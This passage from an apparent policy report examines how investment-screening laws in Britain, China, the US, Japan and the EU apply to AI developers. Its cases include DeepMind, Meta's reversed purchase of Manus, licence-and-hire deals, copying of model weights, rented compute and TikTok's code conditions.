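Model weights should count as an asset under the Act, since they are information with economic value. If a British developer licensed its weights to a foreign company to run on the company's own machines, the minister could call in the licence. It is less clear whether a customer who only sends questions to a model over the internet gains a right to use the weights. If the developer published the weights for anyone to download, an order against one recipient would achieve little.

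The Act can also apply to some assets abroad that are used in connection with activities in the United Kingdom. The government intends to focus on British companies and assets, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026), so it seems unlikely to intervene often in licences between foreign companies.

### DeepMind under today's law

In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, for a reported £400 million. At the time, British ministers could generally intervene in a merger on national security grounds only if the target's British turnover exceeded £70 million or the deal created or increased a large market share. DeepMind had a few dozen researchers, almost no revenue and little market share.

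The 2021 Act does not apply retroactively to Google's purchase of DeepMind, but it would apply to an identical purchase today. Because Google was buying the whole company, it would have to file if DeepMind belonged to the AI sector, which is doubtful under the present definition. DeepMind was studying learning in general, and its program that follows a ball across a screen would count as object tracking only on a strained reading. Under the planned revision, Google would very probably have to file.

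Even without a compulsory filing, the minister could call in the deal within five years, but only within six months of becoming aware of it. Newspapers covered the purchase of DeepMind at once, so the six-month limit would probably have run out in the summer of 2014, well before DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat one of the world's best Go players and the company's importance became clear. The five-year limit helps mainly with deals that the government doesn't know about. It doesn't help with a well-known deal whose importance becomes clear later, whereas Japan's new power is meant partly for such changes.

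If the minister had acted in time, the government could have required Google to keep DeepMind's laboratory in London. It has imposed similar conditions on other buyers from friendly countries. In 2025, for example, it required the buyer of Oxford NanoScience, a maker of scientific equipment, to keep manufacturing in the United Kingdom and supplying from there. But Google kept the laboratory in London anyway, and the condition would not have given Britain much control over the results, since researchers in London can work on models that their parent company trains and stores in America.

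A guarantee of British access to DeepMind's future models would have been more valuable, but officials would have had to think of it in 2014, when the company's main achievement was a system that learned to play video games.

A prohibition could have been expensive for DeepMind. Its annual loss had reached about £470 million by 2018, and it used Google's computers. Few British investors would have paid for both. Moran's argument about the struggling American lithography company also applies here, that a government that keeps a company out of foreign hands may be left with one that cannot compete.

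### Use, capability or compute?

Each way of defining a covered AI company leads to its own mistakes:

| What the law looks at | A company it could miss | A company it could cover needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| Use | A developer whose model has no particular purpose | A start-up whose cameras count shoppers |
| Capability | A developer that has not tested or released its best model | A developer whose once-remarkable model now has many equals |
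| Compute | A developer that trains very efficiently | A developer that spent heavily on a mediocre model |

Defining a technology by its use works for products with a settled purpose, such as missiles or face recognition cameras, but not as well for general-purpose models, because customers choose the uses and can change them quickly. It also relies too much on the company's description of its own work, which the company may have a reason to word carefully.

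Capability is closest to what governments are worried about, but it is hard to establish before a deal. Somebody has to choose the tests and run them, and a model may turn out to be able to do things that nobody tested. The draft *UK ASI Security Bill* shows the problem in an extreme form. Its author, the campaign group ControlAI, defines superintelligence partly by a system's ability to neutralise or circumvent human authorities. An investor could not sensibly apply that test to a company before signing a contract. (The bill concerns AI safety and is not an investment law.)

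Compute is much easier to measure. A common rule of thumb estimates it by multiplying the number of parameters (the model's weights) by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text, and then by six. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 calculations, just under the EU's threshold. With 120 billion parameters, the total is 1.08 × 10^25, just over the threshold, though users might not notice any difference between the two models.

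A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as training methods improve, because developers can reach the same capability with fewer calculations. They can also train a small model on the answers of a larger one, which transfers some of the larger model's ability with a fraction of the computation. The EU partly solves this by using compute only as a presumption and letting the Commission designate other models. Investors can look up most of the covered models on a list that the Commission must publish, a considerable advantage over the British definition.

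All three tests work poorly for a company that has not yet built anything. Mistral raised €105 million in June 2023, a few weeks after it started and before it had released a model. An investor at that stage can get a large stake and a board seat for much less than they would cost later. A law that covers research, as both the British and the European ones do, might apply to such a company, but only if officials are willing to consider its plans.

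A company that the law covers needlessly has to file and wait, usually for no more than 30 working days in Britain. Missing a frontier developer is a more serious mistake, because a foreign investor may learn its training methods before anyone reviews the deal. That favours a broad definition for companies that train general-purpose models or are preparing to, with an exemption for companies that only build on other people's models. A low compute threshold could still exempt university projects and very small developers.

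## China's order to undo Meta's purchase of Manus

The AI company Manus started in Beijing and moved to Singapore in 2025, and the American company Meta bought it at the end of that year. In April 2026, China's planning agency prohibited the purchase, and by September Manus was independent again. The difficult question in this case was where the company was, whereas European and British officials decide whether to screen an AI company mainly by what it makes.

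Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks, such as researching a market or building an app, with little supervision. Nobody has reported that it trains its own frontier models. According to *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026), the latest version of its product includes software that adjusts the behaviour of underlying language models. The case therefore shows how far a government can go to control an AI company's people, code and customers, but it did not involve the weights of a frontier model.

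### From Beijing to Singapore to Meta

Butterfly Effect, the company behind Manus, began in 2022 with a browser extension that let people use several AI models in one place. It launched the Manus agent in March 2025. A month later, the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the company, which prompted an inquiry by the US Treasury, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *卷入大国博弈近一年 Manus何以金蝉脱壳* (2026). Because the United States restricts some investment in Chinese AI, Manus also had reason to relocate outside China for the sake of its American backers.

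In July 2025 Manus moved its head office from Beijing to Singapore, which Fortune (2026) described as a popular destination for Chinese companies that want some distance from their origins. It had offices in Beijing and Wuhan and laid off staff in China as part of the move, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026).

Meta announced the purchase on 29 December 2025, and Manus says the deal took effect the same day. The price was more than $2 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2025). Meta said that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China.

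In January the Chinese commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with rules on export controls, technology trade and outbound investment, according to China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026). These rules all concern what leaves China, but the eventual order relied on a law about foreign investment into the country.

In March the planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), summoned two of Manus's founders to Beijing: Xiao Hong, the chief executive, and Ji Yichao, the chief scientist. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of the foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave the country, according to a Financial Times report cited in Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). The next day a foreign ministry spokesman said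 he was unaware of the matter, according to Caixin's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban* (2026).

On 27 April, the NDRC office that handles security reviews issued a one-sentence order prohibiting the foreign acquisition of Manus and requiring the parties to cancel it. Chan, Leung and Chan (2026) reported in *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* that the notice did not name Meta or give a reason. Meta replied that the deal "complied fully with applicable law". According to Dechert, this was the first prohibition China had disclosed under its review system.

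### What the Chinese law covers

China reviews foreign investment under the Foreign Investment Security Review Measures, which took effect in 2021. Kenneth Zhou, a lawyer at the Beijing firm JunHe, explains that a foreign investor must file before investing in a military business or taking control of a company in certain important sectors, including "key technologies" and important information technology and internet services (Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*). The list has no separate entry for AI, but these categories are broad enough to include most AI companies.

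Under China's rules, control can mean owning more than half of a company's shares, holding enough votes to sway its board, or having any other way to materially influence its decisions, staff, finances or technology. This definition is about as flexible as the American one. Meta bought all of Manus, so the deal clearly gave it control.

A review has three stages of up to 15, 30 and 60 working days, 105 in total, and officials can extend the last one. They can clear a deal, with or without conditions, or prohibit it. If a prohibited deal has already closed, they can order the investor to sell the shares or assets and restore the earlier position. The penalties for failing to file or disobeying a decision include credit-related sanctions, which seem fairly mild for a buyer based in California.

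### How a Singapore company can be a Chinese target

The Measures apply to direct and indirect foreign investment in China. Meta had bought a company in Singapore. Officials have never published the theory that connects the two, and the research firm Trivium China treats this as the main open legal question in *China blocks Meta's Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review*. Lawyers and analysts have suggested several connections:

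- **Chinese affiliates.** Two related companies, Beijing Red Butterfly Technology and Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, were still active when the order came, according to the news site TechNode (2026). If Meta gained control of them through the Singapore parent, it made an indirect investment in China. Japan's new rule on foreign purchases of companies that own Japanese firms works in much the same way.
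- **The origin of the technology.** Engineers developed much of Manus' technology in China. TechNode places core AI algorithms among the technologies that companies may export only with a licence. If Manus needed a licence and had none, Beijing could argue that the technology should never have left and that China never lost jurisdiction over it.
- **People and data.** Zhou thinks regulators look at the substance of a business more than its registered address. The founders, the engineering skills and much of the accumulated data had close ties to China, and moving the holding company did not change that.

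These theories would affect future companies differently. A founder who wanted to avoid Chinese review could close or sell the affiliates before selling the company. Ties of staff and data also weaken as a company hires and finds customers abroad. But the place where engineers wrote the first version of a program never changes, so a power based on origin has no obvious end date.

The affiliates are the most conventional basis for the order, but they do not fully explain its breadth. In November 2026 the same office prohibited SoftBank from buying the Chinese part of the robotics business of ABB, a Swiss company, according to EconoTimes' *China Blocks SoftBank's Acquisition of ABB Robotics Business in China* (2026). Lianhe Zaobao reported that SoftBank and ABB then considered leaving the Chinese operations out of their $5.4 billion deal. Officials could similarly have ordered Meta to give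 up the two Beijing companies. Instead they prohibited the acquisition of the entire Manus platform, which suggests that they mainly wanted the technology and the team that had already moved. This inference is tentative, however, because both decisions are very short.

Zhou believes several concerns contributed to the order, including technology exports, data, rivalry with the United States and the apparent attempt to escape review. His account is plausible, and he knows the system well, but he too is inferring reasons that the NDRC has not given.

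### The leverage behind the order

Even if the NDRC had jurisdiction, it was not clear how it would enforce the order. Trivium China noted that China's power to force a sale was "unclear in practice" because neither Meta nor Manus was in China. Singapore did not object. Chee Hong Tat, a Singaporean minister, said in July that the Chinese intervention had broken no local law, according to China Economic Review's *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026). He added that a company's home country decides whether it may leave. His statements helped Beijing politically, but they did not mean that a Singapore court would have made Meta hand the company back.

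Beijing did not need a foreign court because it had other means of applying pressure:

- The chief executive and the chief scientist were in China and could not leave. Without them, Meta owned a company whose leaders could not come to the office.
- The authorities considered penalties for both companies if they could not fully reverse the deal, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by The American Bazaar (2026).
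- Several former shareholders were Chinese and willing to help. They included the technology group Tencent and the investment firms ZhenFund and HSG (once Sequoia Capital China).
- The government could have added a case under export control law, which carries criminal liability.

The travel ban was probably the most effective of these. In August the Financial Times reported that Beijing planned to lift it after the sale was reversed, according to RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026). By October both men were free to travel, and Xiao had been back to Singapore. The timing is fairly good evidence that Beijing used the ban to secure the reversal, even though the foreign ministry had claimed to know nothing about it. Zhou does not list holding founders in the country among the remedies under the Measures, and the Japanese, American and European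 screening laws have no equivalent.

The order also worked only because the founders went to Beijing when the NDRC called them. The next founders in their position may stay away, and the government would then have to rely much more on the Measures themselves.

### What went back, and what could not

Beijing at first gave Meta and Manus several weeks to reverse the deal and restore Manus' Chinese assets to their original state, but the reversal took about four months. In June the founders were trying to raise $1 billion for a buyback, according to *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026). Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026) reported that by August a group of former investors had bought the company from Meta for $2 billion. The plan still needed regulators' final approval. In early September Manus resumed independent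 operations under its original founders.

| Part of the business | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Shares | Former investors bought them back, and Tencent replaced Benchmark as the largest shareholder |
| Purchase price | Meta recovered $2 billion |
| Founders | They run Manus again and can travel |
| Access to computer systems | From June, Meta shut Manus staff out of its internal data systems and stopped its own staff using Manus for internal projects |
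| User data | Manus deleted what certain users had generated since 29 December 2025 |
| Code and know-how that reached Meta | Neither company has publicly accounted for it |

Returning the money was the easiest part of undoing the deal, but Meta sold Manus for well below the value investors soon put on it. Manus' annualised revenue rose from $100 million when Meta bought it to about $500 million by June, according to a report cited in AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). In October it raised more than $500 million at a valuation of $4 billion, including the new money, which implies a value of a little under $3.5 billion for the business Meta had just sold for $2 billion. The buyers took a risk, since one person familiar with the company doubted that such growth could continue outside Meta, according to Entrepreneur Asia Pacific's *Tencent Eyes Largest Individual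 Stake in Manus* (2026).

The buyback did not restore the old ownership either. Benchmark, the largest shareholder before the sale, had already received its share of Meta's money and did not take part. Chinese investors now hold most of the company, according to a source quoted in Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026). Manus therefore has more Chinese ownership than before the deal, although the order was meant to restore the earlier position.

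In August, Manus told users that regulatory requirements in "specific jurisdictions", which it did not name, made the data deletion necessary. In *A Note to Our Users* (2026), it gave them twelve days to back up their data and said they could upload the backups on 25 August. Much of the data may therefore have returned to Manus almost immediately. The deletion marked a formal break with the months under Meta, but it is hard to say what it protected.

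The technology was harder to recover. Meta began building it into its own chatbots soon after the purchase, according to *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The barrier between the two companies' systems went up only in June, five months after the deal. Meta also told its staff to move existing Manus projects onto its own systems, according to a memo seen by Bloomberg. Meta could delete any code it had copied, and an inspector could perhaps check some of that, but Meta's engineers would still know how Manus had solved particular problems.

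After losing Manus, Meta put more effort into its own agent and released an app called Muse. There is no public evidence that Muse contains anything from Manus. But if Meta did use ideas from Manus in the app, returning the shares would not have removed them.

Intervening before the sale, as in the Makino case, would have left much less to recover. But Meta announced the purchase on the day it closed, so Chinese officials had no public warning. In January, when the commerce ministry announced its inquiry, they could still have pressed to keep the companies separate, but no such effort has become public.

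### Protecting technology, at what price?

The best argument for the order is that letting the deal stand would make security review almost optional. A founder could develop a product in Beijing, move the head office to Singapore and sell to an American buyer six months later. Chinese state media mockingly called this, in rough translation, "going abroad by taking a bath". Trivium China asks what would stop a more important start-up, such as the model developer DeepSeek, from doing the same if the Chinese government ignored the Manus deal.

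Other governments also reverse completed purchases. Britain did so with Newport Wafer Fab, which was still in Wales at the time. China went further by undoing the sale of Manus, which had already moved its head office and most of its staff to another country.

Moran's test for this kind of harm is whether the buyer could get the same technology elsewhere. Manus was one of the best-known agents, but it relied on underlying models, and many companies were building agents. Meta soon had its own agent. This could mean that the technology was replaceable and China lost little by letting it go, or that Meta had learned enough in five months to replace it. The evidence does not show which is true, but either way the order did not keep Meta out of the market for agents.

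Keeping skilled people may have mattered more. According to the Financial Times, officials saw the sale as a threat to China's ability to keep homegrown technology and talent. The order has had some success by that measure. In October Manus advertised 17 kinds of job, all in Beijing, and it is preparing a product for the Chinese market. But it kept its overseas headquarters in Singapore, where it has more than a hundred staff.

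One objection to the order is that it used a law on investment in China to undo a sale between an American buyer and a Singapore company. Another is that the government gave no reasons, so nobody outside it can say exactly why the law applied. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) argues, sensibly, that clear security boundaries reassure foreign investors who follow the rules, but the one-sentence notice doesn't show where the boundary is. An investor considering another Chinese-founded company in Singapore cannot tell whether closing the company's last Beijing office would make a difference.

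Investors and founders seem to have become more cautious. DeepLearning.AI reports that founders in China are cancelling plans to move abroad, sell their companies or raise American and European money, though it gives no names or figures. Zhou tells founders and investors that they can no longer count on a profitable sale to a foreign technology company. Separately, according to the law firm Withers (2026), China's securities regulator now prefers companies to list their Chinese entity directly in Hong Kong instead of using an offshore holding company, which affects how foreign investors plan to sell their stakes.

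Manus is a partial counterexample, since it raised $500 million within six months of the order, though the investors named in that round were mostly Chinese firms. Although IDG Capital, which helped lead the round, has long invested in dollars, no American technology company took part. A successful Chinese AI start-up can still raise money, but selling it to a foreign buyer has become harder. The prospect of such a sale is one reason foreign funds invest early.

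The order could also encourage the departures it was meant to prevent. Trivium warns that founders may avoid starting companies in China, or leave before they attract attention. A team that moved before writing any code would have no affiliates to close and no Chinese technology to license. Beijing would then have much less leverage than it had over Manus, though it could still put pressure on founders who visited China.

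## Why an AI developer is harder to screen than a factory

Much of a factory's value is in buildings and machines that a government can count and that take months to move, though its owner also learns things, which is why Japan stopped the Makino sale. At an AI developer, far more of the value is in a computer file and in the heads of a few hundred people. After China undid the Manus purchase, Meta had its money back and investors had the shares, but Meta's engineers still knew whatever they had learned in five months.

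### Hiring the team and leaving the company behind

A buyer can get an AI developer's key staff without buying any shares. In a licence-and-hire deal, it licenses the developer's technology and hires those people.

The best-documented example is Microsoft's deal with Inflection, an American developer whose chatbot was called Pi. Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in March 2022. Two years later Microsoft hired almost the whole team. Britain's merger authority, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), investigated. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) describes five parts of the deal, with the prices removed:

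1. Job offers. Suleyman became chief executive of Microsoft AI, and Simonyan its chief scientist.
2. A non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property as it stood on the day of the agreement.
3. A waiver. In return for a payment, Inflection and its shareholders gave up any legal claims over the hiring.
4. A larger line of credit, with fewer limits on how Inflection could spend it.
5. Technical support for Inflection during a transition, from its own former employees.

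According to press reports, Microsoft paid about $650 million, most of it for the licence. Microsoft told the CMA that buying Inflection outright was not an option. It already had a chatbot and did not want Pi's users or another trademark, so it had no use for most of what it would have gained by buying the shares.

The CMA decided it could review the deal as a merger. It reasoned that AI technology quickly becomes obsolete unless someone keeps developing it, so the development team is the core of the business. A buyer that hires such a team may therefore have acquired an "enterprise", even if it takes no other assets. The CMA cleared the deal in September 2024 because Pi had few users and competitors did not see it as much of a threat. Competition lawyer Ronan Scanlan warned that a "vast number" of companies might now have to ask whether hiring staff was a merger, according to Steptoe's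 *Global Competition Review Quotes Ronan Scanlan on CMA’s Decision*.

Germany's competition authority also concluded in November 2024 that such a deal could count as a merger, but it could not act because Inflection did too little business in Germany.

Nvidia's deal with Groq was much larger. Groq designs chips for inference, or running a trained model. On 24 December 2025 it granted Nvidia a non-exclusive licence to its technology. Its founder, Jonathan Ross, its president, Sunny Madra, and other staff moved to Nvidia. Groq stayed independent under a new chief executive and kept its cloud service running, according to its announcement in IEEE ComSoc's *Groq and Nvidia in non-exclusive AI Inference technology licensing agreement*.

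The price of the deal was $17 billion according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026), and $20 billion according to a letter to Nvidia from Senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026). Three months earlier, investors had valued all of Groq at $6.9 billion. Even at $17 billion, Nvidia paid more than twice that valuation for a licence that Groq could also grant to others, which suggests that it was paying for more than the licence.

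The senators said the deal "appears to be structured to evade scrutiny by antitrust regulators". Reuters, citing the New York Times, reported in September 2026 that the Justice Department had begun investigating that possibility soon after the deal was announced and had sent Nvidia a formal request for information. Nvidia replied that the deal showed how the American system rewards entrepreneurs and benefits consumers.

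### If the buyer were foreign

Microsoft and Nvidia are American, so neither deal involved foreign investment. Suppose a foreign company pays a developer for a non-exclusive licence to its models, code and training methods, hires 60 of its 70 staff and buys no shares. The answers below are inferences from each set of rules.

| Where the developer is | Could investment screening reach the deal? | Why |
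|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Yes, if the minister calls it in | A licence to use code or designs can count as control of an asset |
| China | Probably | Control includes material influence over a company's staff or technology |
| United States | Arguable | CFIUS would have to treat the staff and technology together as an American business |
| Japan | Probably not | The developer keeps its business, so it has not transferred one |
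| European Union | Not under the common minimum | The minimum covers investments in companies, though national laws may go further |

Under American rules, the answer depends on what counts as a business. In one example from the CFIUS regulations, a foreign company that buys an empty warehouse has not acquired an American business, but it has if it also takes over the warehouse's staff, customer list and software. A deal like Inflection's with a foreign company would look rather like the second case, except that the developer would keep its own copy of the technology and could say that it was still in business.

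Congress has considered this gap before. An early version of the 2018 law that widened CFIUS's powers would have covered some deals in which an American company supplies technology and support to a foreign one. After objections from industry, Congress left such deals to export control. Export control is useful for a chip designer like Groq, because the United States controls much advanced chip technology, but much less useful for a company that only trains models, because the Commerce Department no longer controls model weights.

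Merger control is an unreliable substitute for investment screening. The CMA could review Microsoft's deal with Inflection because the two companies together had more than 25% of British visits to chatbots. Inflection contributed at most five percentage points, and the CMA counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's. The CMA probably could not have used the same test to review a similar deal by a foreign buyer with no chatbot in Britain.

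Even the British power over assets covers little if the foreign company offers the engineers better jobs instead of taking a licence. Japan makes certain investors promise not to recruit from the company they invest in, but a rival that owns no shares can hire whomever it likes, subject to employment contracts and trade secret law. China responded in the Manus case by keeping the founders in the country, an approach most democracies could not or should not copy.

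### A copy cannot be sold back

DeepSeek-V3, a model that the Chinese developer DeepSeek released for anyone to download in December 2024, gives an idea of how large a big model is. It has 671 billion parameters, most of which take up one byte each, so the weights come to roughly 700 gigabytes. They fit on a portable drive. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, the transfer takes about an hour and a half:

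700 × 10⁹ bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 5,600 seconds.

Running the copy takes more equipment, but a single server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has about 1,100 gigabytes of chip memory, enough to hold the whole model. Serving millions of users would take thousands of chips, but a government that wanted the model for its own analysts or hackers would need far fewer.

A forced sale works on shares because an investor that sells its shares no longer has them. Model weights are files that can be copied without removing the original, so the investor may still have them after the sale. A government can order the investor to delete its copy and can inspect any computers it knows about, but no inspection can prove that no other copy exists.

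Because the file is large, a developer can slow a thief down, and make them more likely to be caught, by limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold its weights. At ten megabits per second, the same 700 gigabytes take about six and a half days to copy. Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in 2025. They work well against an intruder but much less well against an owner, who can appoint the managers who set the limit.

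If the CMA is right that models soon become obsolete without the people who develop them, a stolen copy of a model's weights also loses value quickly when the buyer takes none of the staff. The loss is therefore less permanent than that of, say, a missile design that stays useful for decades. But if the model can already find weaknesses in banks' and power companies' software, a foreign intelligence service could do a lot of harm with it before a better model came along. Training methods probably keep their value longer than any one set of weights, and a person can memorize the most important ones.

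### Renting what you may not buy

A factory normally owns its machines or has them on its site, but an AI developer can rent its computing power from a company in another country without owning any chips.

American export controls stop Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips without a licence. Since November 2023 the controls have also covered those companies' subsidiaries abroad (Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*). But these companies could still rent time on the chips in other countries (TechSpot, *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*).

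Ownership review cannot stop a foreign developer from training a model in a data centre it has not invested in. For example, a Chinese developer could send data to a data centre in Malaysia whose Malaysian owners any screening authority would approve, and get back a trained model. The developer would have invested in neither the data centre nor the company that made the chips, so there would be no investment to examine.

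The American government closed part of the gap with an export control that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule should keep companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on chips, according to a press release from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026). The Treasury, which chairs CFIUS, and the National Security Council wrote the rule, so officials who know investment screening well seem to have accepted that this problem needed a tool other than screening.

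The rule applies to whoever ships or transfers the chips. They need a licence, anywhere in the world, if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Significant means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the limit is

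12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

TechPowerUp's *U.S. Cracks Down on China Renting AI GPUs Through Overseas Data Centers* puts the equivalent at about 330 of the newer B200s. Data centres that work together as one system count as one, and going through a cloud reseller makes no difference. Systems that only recommend products or videos are exempt.

Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also covers later changes of use. If a data centre starts with European customers and adds a large Chinese customer two years later, transferring the chips to that use requires a licence. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

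The limit is low for a frontier developer but high enough to train a capable model. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours to train DeepSeek-V3, on a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. With 750 such chips, that training would take about 3,700 hours, or five months. A Chinese company could therefore rent enough chips to train a model of that class without anyone needing a licence, provided the data centre had no other large Chinese customers. A model that needed 30 times as much computation would take more than 12 years on the same number of chips.

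The rule is an export control, but like investment screening it requires officials to establish who ultimately owns a company, in this case the customer. A Chinese firm that rents from a data centre through a front company in Singapore is about as hard to identify as an investor who buys shares in Japan through a nominee. The data centre has to detect the front company, even though it earns money from the rental.

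Renting computing power also gives the provider influence over the developer. According to the law firm Weil, the British authority found that Google had no material influence over Anthropic's commercial policy, partly because Anthropic's agreements for computing power and distribution were not exclusive. A developer that could rent from only one foreign company would be in a weaker position, even if that company owned none of its shares.

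### Months against years

Inflection lost almost its entire staff two years after it was founded. That is less than half the five-year period in which Britain and several other countries can call in a deal for review, and such rapid change is ordinary in this industry. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, $183 billion that September and $380 billion in February 2026. A 1% stake became about six times as valuable in eleven months, while the company's models became far more capable.

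Governments change their lists of sectors more slowly, as the long waits for the new British and European definitions of AI show. Reviews of complicated relationships can also be slow. According to Macfarlanes' *Open and shut?*, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) spent 15 months on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI before deciding that it had no jurisdiction. It first asked for comments in December 2023. The timetable in the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* shows that the formal inquiry opened on 4 March 2025 and ended the next day. By then the partnership had changed, because Microsoft had agreed in January 2025 that OpenAI could buy more of its computing power elsewhere, which made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft.

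This was a competition inquiry. Investment reviews are usually much quicker, and Japan's take about nine working days on average. The main difficulty is that even a quick review is based on what the company can do at the time, and a company that is off the list when the investor buys may clearly belong on it a year later.

Conditions on an investment can also become outdated. Those on most of US Steel's plants can run until 2035 because a steelworks will still be recognisable by then. A condition that named an AI developer's current model would probably be out of date within a year. Officials can write broader conditions, such as no access to any model or training method, but these are harder to check.

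### Inspecting code: the TikTok test

The American government has spent years trying to find conditions that would make TikTok, a foreign-owned app, safe. ByteDance, a Chinese company, bought the video app Musical.ly in 2017 and merged it into TikTok. CFIUS opened a review in 2019, and President Trump ordered ByteDance to give up the American business in August 2020. ByteDance sued, then negotiated with the government over conditions for about two years.

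Officials rejected ByteDance's proposal, though it was thorough. The American software company Oracle would have stored American users' data and inspected the source code, and the government could have had TikTok shut down for certain violations. In court in 2024, the government said TikTok had about two billion lines of code and that Oracle had estimated it would need three years to review them. Programmers would have kept changing the code during that time.

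Congress then gave ByteDance a choice between a sale and a ban. This led in January 2026 to a joint venture for TikTok's American business. Oracle, Silver Lake (an American investment firm) and MGX of Abu Dhabi each own 15%, and ByteDance keeps 19.9%. The venture is responsible for user data, content moderation and the security of the recommendation algorithm, which chooses the videos people see. It is supposed to retrain that algorithm on American users' data, inside Oracle's cloud. ByteDance kept advertising and online shopping.

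TikTok's algorithm is a fair stand-in for an AI model, since it too combines code with numbers learned from data. Setting its conditions beside those for a steelworks and an AI developer shows where checking gets difficult:

| Condition | How to check it | What the check could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a steelworks open | Visit it, or wait for the workers to complain | Very little |
| Store users' data in a certain place | Inspect the servers and record the traffic | Someone with permission to read the data and pass it on |
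| Put nothing harmful in the code | Review the code and build the app from the reviewed version | Anything hidden in two billion changing lines |
| Keep foreign influence out of the algorithm | Retrain it and test what it recommends | A slight bias that no test was looking for |
| Give an AI investor no technical information | Keep access logs and question staff | A conversation |

The 2026 deal's safeguards for the algorithm rely less on watching ByteDance than the earlier proposal's did. Retraining replaces the learned numbers that nobody could fully inspect, and new owners hold a majority stake. This approach is probably sounder, but ByteDance reportedly licenses the underlying algorithm to the venture, which is hard to reconcile with Congress's wish to end their cooperation on it. Oracle also owns part of the business whose code it checks.

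This solution would be difficult to copy at a frontier AI developer. Retraining a recommendation system on one country's data is manageable, but retraining a frontier model from scratch means repeating the most expensive thing the company does. The TikTok arrangements were also designed for a different danger. American officials feared what ByteDance might put into TikTok or take from its users, but they had no reason to worry that it would steal the algorithm, because ByteDance had written it. With a foreign investor in an American developer, the first fear is that know-how will leave.

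Some conditions imposed on an AI developer could still be fairly reliable. The government could require the developer to keep its weights on machines that limit outgoing data, to have two people approve any access, and to let an outside firm read the logs. Breaches of these rules leave traces, but the logs would not show what an engineer tells a board observer in conversation.

### Why a frontier developer may be easier to screen

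Officials do have some advantages with AI developers that they lack with factories. First, there are so few frontier developers that a government could assign a full-time team to each one in its country. When Representative Scott Franklin presented a bill on frontier AI in July 2026, he described its targets as a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Japan, by contrast, has nearly 1,900 listed companies in its designated sectors, and its unlisted toolmakers and chemical firms include others whose importance officials have not yet noticed.

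These companies are also famous, so newspapers report a fund's investment in OpenAI the same day, while a foreign fund that bought half of a small photoresist maker might go unnoticed for months. Officials therefore know whom to ask about the OpenAI investor's rights, even if they don't know what those rights are.

Frontier AI developers raise money every few months, which gives governments repeated chances to act. Makino's owners could have sold the company only once, so the ministers had to get the decision right the first time. If officials find that an AI developer's existing investor has been asking for technical information, they can raise the matter when that investor wants to join the next round, as long as the law lets them review it. An investor that expects to come back therefore has a reason to behave, although the developer's need for money also makes it reluctant to offend its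 investors.

A frontier developer cannot easily move abroad to avoid screening. Manus could move to Singapore because it mostly relied on other companies' models, whereas training a frontier model takes many chips and a lot of electricity. Stargate's first site, in Abilene, Texas, was planned to draw about 1.2 gigawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Such a site takes years to plan, needs a grid connection and uses chips subject to American export controls, so a government can find it even after losing track of the developer's shareholders.

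An AI developer's reliance on its staff can protect it from a foreign takeover as well as make it vulnerable. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. The board agreed to reinstate him within days. If engineers distrusted a foreign buyer, they might leave after the purchase, and the buyer would be left with little more than office leases and an ageing model. But the same episode shows that a rival with enough money could gain most of a developer's abilities in a weekend by hiring its staff, without seeking approval from any screening authority.

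These advantages make a large purchase of shares in an established frontier developer one of the easier deals for a government to catch. They are weaker for a start-up that has not yet trained a model, because it is small and obscure and has no data centre. They also do little to help officials find out what an investor learns after the deal. Officials are often more likely to overlook the purchase of a factory, but they have a better chance of seeing what the buyer does with it.

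### Developers with no foreign owner

Investment screening does not apply to a developer whose owners are all domestic. Such a company could release a dangerous model, or lose its weights to a foreign intelligence service through poor security, and no investor would have to file for screening.

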